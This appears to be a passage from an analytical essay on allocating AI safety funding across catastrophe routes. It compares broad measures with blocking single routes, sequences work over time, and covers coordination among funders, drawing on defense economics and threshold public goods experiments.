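If the repair rate is fixed, this is the square-root curve that favored an even split. If the defender raises both rates in proportion, returns are constant. Neither case gives a reason to concentrate effort. The two models differ in how they assume an attacker's chance of success rises with effort, so a funder would need to know something about that relationship before treating deterrence as a threshold.

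### One measure that covers every route

When routes are linked, working on what they share becomes more attractive. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) compares guarding individual sites with border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed. For AI, better security at the leading labs or a reliable way to halt dangerous training runs might reduce the risk from several routes at once.

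Suppose one broad measure takes 20 units, the same as blocking two routes, and lowers the probability that each of the five independent routes fires from 0.2 to 0.1. The survival probability is then 0.9⁵ = 0.590, compared with 0.512 for blocking two. The table adds routes with a common cause and two kinds of attacker. In the attacker cases, the broad measure halves the chance that an attacker appears.

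| Link between routes | No work | Block two routes | Broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.328 | 0.512 | 0.590 |
| All fire together | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Attacker never switches | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Attacker always switches | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

One measure may not be able to halve every risk, but a smaller cut can still make it worth choosing. With five independent routes at q = 0.2, it must cut each firing probability by 37 percent to match blocking two routes. At q = 0.9, a 17 percent cut is enough. The required cut also falls as the number of routes grows, to 18 percent with ten routes at q = 0.2. Against an attacker who always switches, any reduction across all routes is better than blocking two.

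In *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier similarly find that the best plan moves money from individual assets to shared protection as the number of assets per city rises. But the results depend heavily on how cost-effective each kind of protection is. Changing one cost-effectiveness parameter from 0.1 to 0.075 altered how spending on individual assets and on city-wide protection responded to the number of cities.

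Those estimates are hard to make. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, point out that comparing a stronger building with a lower chance of smuggled weapons is harder than choosing which targets to strengthen, which is fairly straightforward. In their case study of critical assets in Wisconsin, their plan was in some cases substantially better than the historical budget, which suggests that the effort can be worthwhile.

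A broad measure can also have a threshold. If it does nothing until it receives all 20 units, splitting the budget equally between it and one route blocks that route but wastes the 10 units spent on the broad measure. The survival probability is then 0.410. The funder should still concentrate the budget, but on the broad measure.

That advice can change as the budget grows, because each further blocked route adds more than the last. With 30 units, the broad measure plus one blocked route gives 0.656, slightly better than the 0.640 from blocking three. With 40 units, the broad measure plus two blocked routes gives 0.729, but blocking four gives 0.8. A broad measure is therefore most useful to a funder who can't afford to block most of the routes. *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets* (Hausken, 2014) finds that defenders prefer to have both kinds of protection, but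 its assumptions roughly rule out convex returns.

For a given average effect, a shared defense that fails on every route at once gives a better chance of survival than defenses that fail independently. If a measure has a 50 percent chance of blocking all five routes and otherwise does nothing, the survival probability is 0.664, compared with 0.590 if it blocks each route independently half the time. As with a shared threshold, it helps if the successes come together. The common worry that a shared defense is a single point of failure is more reasonable when that defense would replace several different ones and is no more reliable than each of them.

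Some broad measures also do little for the worst catastrophes. Zhuang and Bier (2007) note that the "all-hazards" approach, which looks for protections that work against both terrorism and natural disasters, tends to focus on emergency response more than prevention. Hospitals and food reserves could save many lives after a limited disaster, but they can't help if no one survives.

A measure that protects against most routes may make another one worse. For example, restricting powerful models to trusted parties might increase the danger from concentrated power. If the broad measure halves the danger on four routes but raises the danger on the fifth from 20 to 22 percent, it is only about as good as blocking two routes. If it raises the danger on the fifth to 50 percent, it is no better than doing nothing.

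## Blocking routes in sequence and dividing the work among funders

So far, we have assumed that the funder spends the whole budget at once and that a neglected route stays neglected. In practice, money arrives every year, so a field can concentrate on one route now and cover the others later.

Suppose there are four independent routes, and blocking each one takes a year of the whole field's effort. Each unblocked route has a 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The field can split its effort evenly and block all four after four years, or it can work on one route at a time and block one each year. The table shows how many routes are still unblocked during each year.

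| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total route-years | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.44 |
| One at a time | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.60 |

The survival probability is 0.95 raised to the number of route-years. Both plans cost the same and give every route an equal share over the four years. The only difference is that the second provides some protection early.

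The advantage of finishing routes one at a time grows with the number of routes. Working on all n routes at once leaves n² route-years of exposure, while finishing them one at a time leaves n(n + 1)/2, which is close to half as much when n is large. With ten routes, the survival probability is 0.006 when working on all of them at once and 0.06 when finishing them one at a time.

When the thresholds are known and people can move freely between routes, for any plan that works on several routes at once, some sequence is at least as good. That sequence takes the routes in the order in which the parallel plan would finish them. By the time a field following the parallel plan finishes its third route, it has done the work needed to block three routes, plus any work on the others. If it had worked only on those three, one after another, it would have finished them by then or sooner.

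### What partial work changes

The comparison changes if partial work removes part of a route's yearly risk. In the next table, completing a fraction x of the work needed to block a route removes a fraction F(x) of its yearly risk.

| Returns | All four at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing, F = √x | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Constant, F = x | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Convex, F = x² | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Threshold | 0.44 | 0.60 |

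Each route is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe over any short period, so the total risk is close to the sum of the routes' individual risks. Convex returns are therefore enough to favor working on one route at a time. If returns are diminishing, the field should still work on all the routes at once.

### Which route to finish first

If the whole field would need three years to block route A, which has a 10 percent yearly risk, and one year to block route B, which has a 5 percent yearly risk, it should start with B. B is then open for one year and A for four, so the probability of survival is 0.623. Starting with A, the more dangerous route, gives 0.594, only slightly better than the 0.592 from splitting the field evenly between the two routes until B is blocked.

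The general rule is to divide each route's −ln(1 − yearly risk) by the years of work it needs, and start with the route that has the highest result. Swapping two neighboring routes in the sequence shows why. Doing B first leaves A open for the one year B takes, while doing A first leaves B open for the three years A takes.

Unlike the value-for-money ranking in the knapsack problem, this one always gives the best order, because the field eventually pays for every route.

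### When the sequence fails

The advantage disappears if all the danger falls on a single date, such as the release of a particular model. If the date is at least four years away, both plans block all four routes in time and the order doesn't matter. If it is two years away, the field doesn't get to the last two routes in time, and the choice is the same as in the earlier threshold comparison.

A field that doesn't know the date still has a reason to finish routes one by one. Suppose the date is equally likely to be the end of any of the four years, and each open route then has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Working in sequence gives a survival probability of 0.47, compared with 0.30 for working on all four routes at once, because working in parallel blocks no route until the end of the fourth year.

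Routes may also become dangerous at different times. Suppose two routes each take a year to block. One has a 5 percent yearly risk from the start, while the other is harmless for a year and then has a 30 percent yearly risk. Blocking the route that is already dangerous first gives a 0.67 probability of surviving the two years, compared with 0.90 for blocking the other first. If both routes became dangerous on the same day and there was only time to block one before then, no order would block both in time.

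The most practical problem with working in sequence is that researchers can't all change fields every year. An expert on pathogens may be of little use in interpretability. If the field has four equal groups of specialists, each trained for one route, a sequence puts three groups outside their specialty at any time. Working in sequence then does better than keeping each group on its own route only if people outside their specialty work at least half as fast as the specialists.

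Even people with the right skills may get in each other's way. If no route can use more than half the field at once, the field can at best finish two routes after two years and the other two after four. That gives 12 route-years of exposure and a survival probability of 0.54.

Finished safeguards may also need upkeep. If maintaining each blocked route takes a tenth of the field's effort, the later routes take longer to block and the survival probability for the sequence falls from 0.60 to 0.56, still well above 0.44.

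A bigger danger is getting stuck on one route. If the first route turns out to need ten years of work instead of one, the other three stay open all that time. Because the thresholds are uncertain, as discussed earlier, the field should decide in advance when to give up on a route and move to the next.

### Doing safety work early

The timing of safety work matters even when there is only one kind of danger. In Gan's model, an AI lab goes through an 18-month takeoff period that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies all later risk by e^(−S). Adding 0.69 to S halves the monthly risk from then on.

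The lab has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if it goes at full speed and devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. The lab can lower the risk by moving computing power from customers to safety research, but a regulator limits how much service customers may lose.

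| Plan | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent of computing power to safety throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, starting above a third and falling to 5 percent | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last three plans. Spending early is better partly because early knowledge reduces the risk for more of the period, and partly because customers lose less when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. A single well-timed switch achieves most of the gain, so the lab doesn't need a complicated schedule.

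Gan notes that the result assumes that the regulator gives services the same weight at every date, that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and that progress in safety depends on the share of computing power safety research receives, not the absolute amount. Stronger models could also make safety research more productive, which is a reason to wait, but productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the period to reverse the result.

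The model combines all routes into one risk, a loss of human control over AI, so it involves no choice among them. Its safety knowledge protects against everything that comes later, whereas a year of work in the four-route example removes only a quarter of the danger. More computing power for safety also has diminishing returns in the model. The model therefore gives a reason to do safety work early, but no reason to do it one route at a time.

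A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines when a lab should delay a pause in development instead of taking it early. Waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and knowledge from an earlier pause would have lost its value by the time it was needed. Safeguards can also lose their value when routes are blocked in sequence, so the first route blocked should preferably be one whose safeguards will still work on later models.

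### Twelve funders and two routes

Blocking routes in sequence requires somebody to decide which comes first, and no single person runs the AI safety field. Suppose twelve funders have one unit of money each, and there are two routes, each with a 50 percent chance of firing and a threshold of 10 units.

If six funders choose each route, they block neither, and the survival probability is 0.25. No funder can raise it alone, because moving one unit gives a 7/5 split, which also blocks neither route. If all twelve choose the same route, they block it with two units to spare, and the survival probability doubles to 0.5. Economists call this a *coordination problem*. Every funder would prefer the second outcome, but blocking a route from a 6/6 split requires four funders to move together.

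Every split from 8/4 to 4/8 is stuck in the same way. At 9/3, any of the three funders on the smaller route can complete the larger one by switching. If each funder picks a route by coin flip, the chance that at least ten pick the same one is about 4 percent.

A unit of money therefore makes a difference only if exactly nine other units go to the same route. For a funder who knows nothing about the other eleven and assumes that each picks a route by coin flip, giving to either route raises the survival probability by 0.7 percentage points on average. If eight of the others have publicly committed to the first route and three are still flipping coins, giving to the first route raises it by 9.4 points, 14 times as much, while giving to the second achieves nothing.

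The usual advice to look for neglected problems assumes diminishing returns, where the next dollar achieves less on a crowded route. When a route has a threshold, a funder should instead join the others on it until there is enough money to reach the threshold, and then avoid it. The funder needs to know what others have committed in both cases, but the same commitments can be a reason to avoid a route with diminishing returns and to join one that is still short of its threshold.

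Suppose funders disagree about which route is more dangerous. Six think the first has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the second a 40 percent chance, while the other six think the reverse. By either group's estimate, the probability of survival is 0.6 if all twelve units go to the route it considers more dangerous, 0.4 if they all go to the other route, and 0.24 if the money is split evenly. Each group should therefore be willing to fund the route it considers less dangerous if the alternative is an even split.

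Taking turns might make this easier to accept. If each of the twelve funders gives one unit per year and unfinished work keeps its value, they can block one route after 10 months and the other after 20. A 6/6 split would block both after 20 months. The group whose favorite route goes second therefore waits no longer than it would under the split, and the other route is blocked 10 months sooner.

### Experiments with several projects

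*Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014) tested whether having more projects makes it harder to fund any of them. Students in groups of four each received 55 tokens per round for 12 rounds. They could keep their tokens or give them to a shared project, which paid everyone in the group if it received at least 132 tokens. Otherwise it paid nothing and the contributions were lost. Each group had 220 tokens per round, enough to fund only one project.

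Some groups had one project to choose from and others had four. There were 12 groups in each version of the experiment.

| Projects available | Success in round 1 | Success over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 81% |
| Four identical | 0% | 48% |
| Four identical, with one suggested at random | 58% | 63% |
| One better than the other three | 75% | 81% |
| One worse than the other three | 0% | 38% |

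With four identical projects, no group succeeded in the first round. Many groups later settled on one project, but contributions averaged 28 tokens per round, compared with 37 when there was only one project. A random suggestion helped a great deal at first, but its effect over the whole experiment was smaller and not statistically significant.

The last row is the most relevant to funders who disagree about small differences between routes. The worse project was the easiest to agree on because it was the only one that stood out, and each player would have earned more if they had all funded it. Instead, most players backed the three slightly better projects and often failed to fund any of them.

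The problem persisted in another version where each player had 220 tokens, which gave the group enough to fund all four projects. Groups funded at least one project in 77 percent of rounds, but all four in only 24 percent. If survival required blocking every route, most of those rounds would have failed.

These players couldn't see one another's contributions until the end of each round. In *Seeds to Succeed*, Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009) tested what happens when one person gives first and the other sees the amount. Each student in a pair could give up to 10 units to a project that paid nothing unless their combined gifts covered a fixed cost. When the cost was 8 units, seeing the first gift raised the success rate from 40 to 76 percent.

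When the cost was 6 units, success was above 80 percent either way, partly because many players covered the entire cost themselves to be safe. Seeing other people's commitments mattered most when the threshold was too high for one person to meet alone, which is probably usually the case for AI catastrophe routes. One drawback was that the first giver could leave most of the cost to the second. When the cost was 8 units, the most common result was that the first player gave 2 and the second gave 6.

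If only a few funders compare notes privately, the field as a whole may still fail to coordinate. Deck and Nikiforakis (2010), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, found a similar failure in a strict weakest-link game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Almost all groups reached the best outcome when everyone could watch everyone else's choices in real time. When people could see only their immediate neighbors' choices, they did no better than people who saw nothing.

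All of these were games with small sums, clear rules and known thresholds. Real funders can talk to each other, which should help, but they have to agree on the threshold before they can tell whether they have reached it.

### Ways to coordinate

Funders could give their money to an intermediary that chooses the route for all of them. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, tested this in an experiment with 12 projects. In some versions, players could pass tokens to a randomly chosen group member, who acted as the intermediary. Groups funded a project in 39 percent of rounds without an intermediary, 66 percent when the intermediary had to spend the tokens on projects, and 30 percent when the intermediary could keep them. A pooled fund for AI safety might therefore need binding rules on how it spends the money, not just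 a good reputation.

Funders can also make conditional pledges. A funder can promise a grant that takes effect only if nine others join, so it loses nothing if they don't. This works like a refund, and *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds* (Coats, Gronberg and Grosskopf, 2009) found that full refunds led to better results when people contributed at the same time.

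A large funder can sometimes break the deadlock alone. If one funder holds four of the twelve units, moving them turns a 6/6 split into 10/2. But the rest of the field may then follow that funder's judgment even when it is poor. In the experiments reported in *Pro-Rich and Progressive* (Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues), groups tended to fund the project that their wealthiest member preferred.

### A broad field of specialists

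Specialized organizations can together cover every route. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five organizations with 10 units of effort each. Blocking a route takes 10 units, all from one organization, because partial work from different organizations can't be combined.

If every organization spreads its money evenly, each spends 2 units on every route and none blocks a route. If each organization spends all its money on a different route, they block all five.

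| How the organizations divide their money | Survival probability |
|---|---|
| Each spreads its money over all five routes | 0.33 |
| Each picks one route at random | 0.70 |
| Each takes a different route | 1.00 |

In both the first and last rows, the field spends a total of 10 units on each route, but in one case it blocks every route and in the other it blocks none. The totals alone therefore don't show whether the routes are blocked, and a broad portfolio for the field is no reason for each organization to have one.

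The middle row shows how specializing without checking what others are doing lowers the chance of survival. Five random choices cover only 3.4 different routes on average. If all five organizations instead started at the top of the same ranking, they would all pick the same route, and the survival probability would be even lower, at 0.41.

Relying on one organization per route is also fragile, because a route stays open if its organization closes or does poor work. If each organization independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, the survival probability for the five specialists falls from 1 to 0.90. That is still far better than the 0.33 from five organizations that each try to cover every route.
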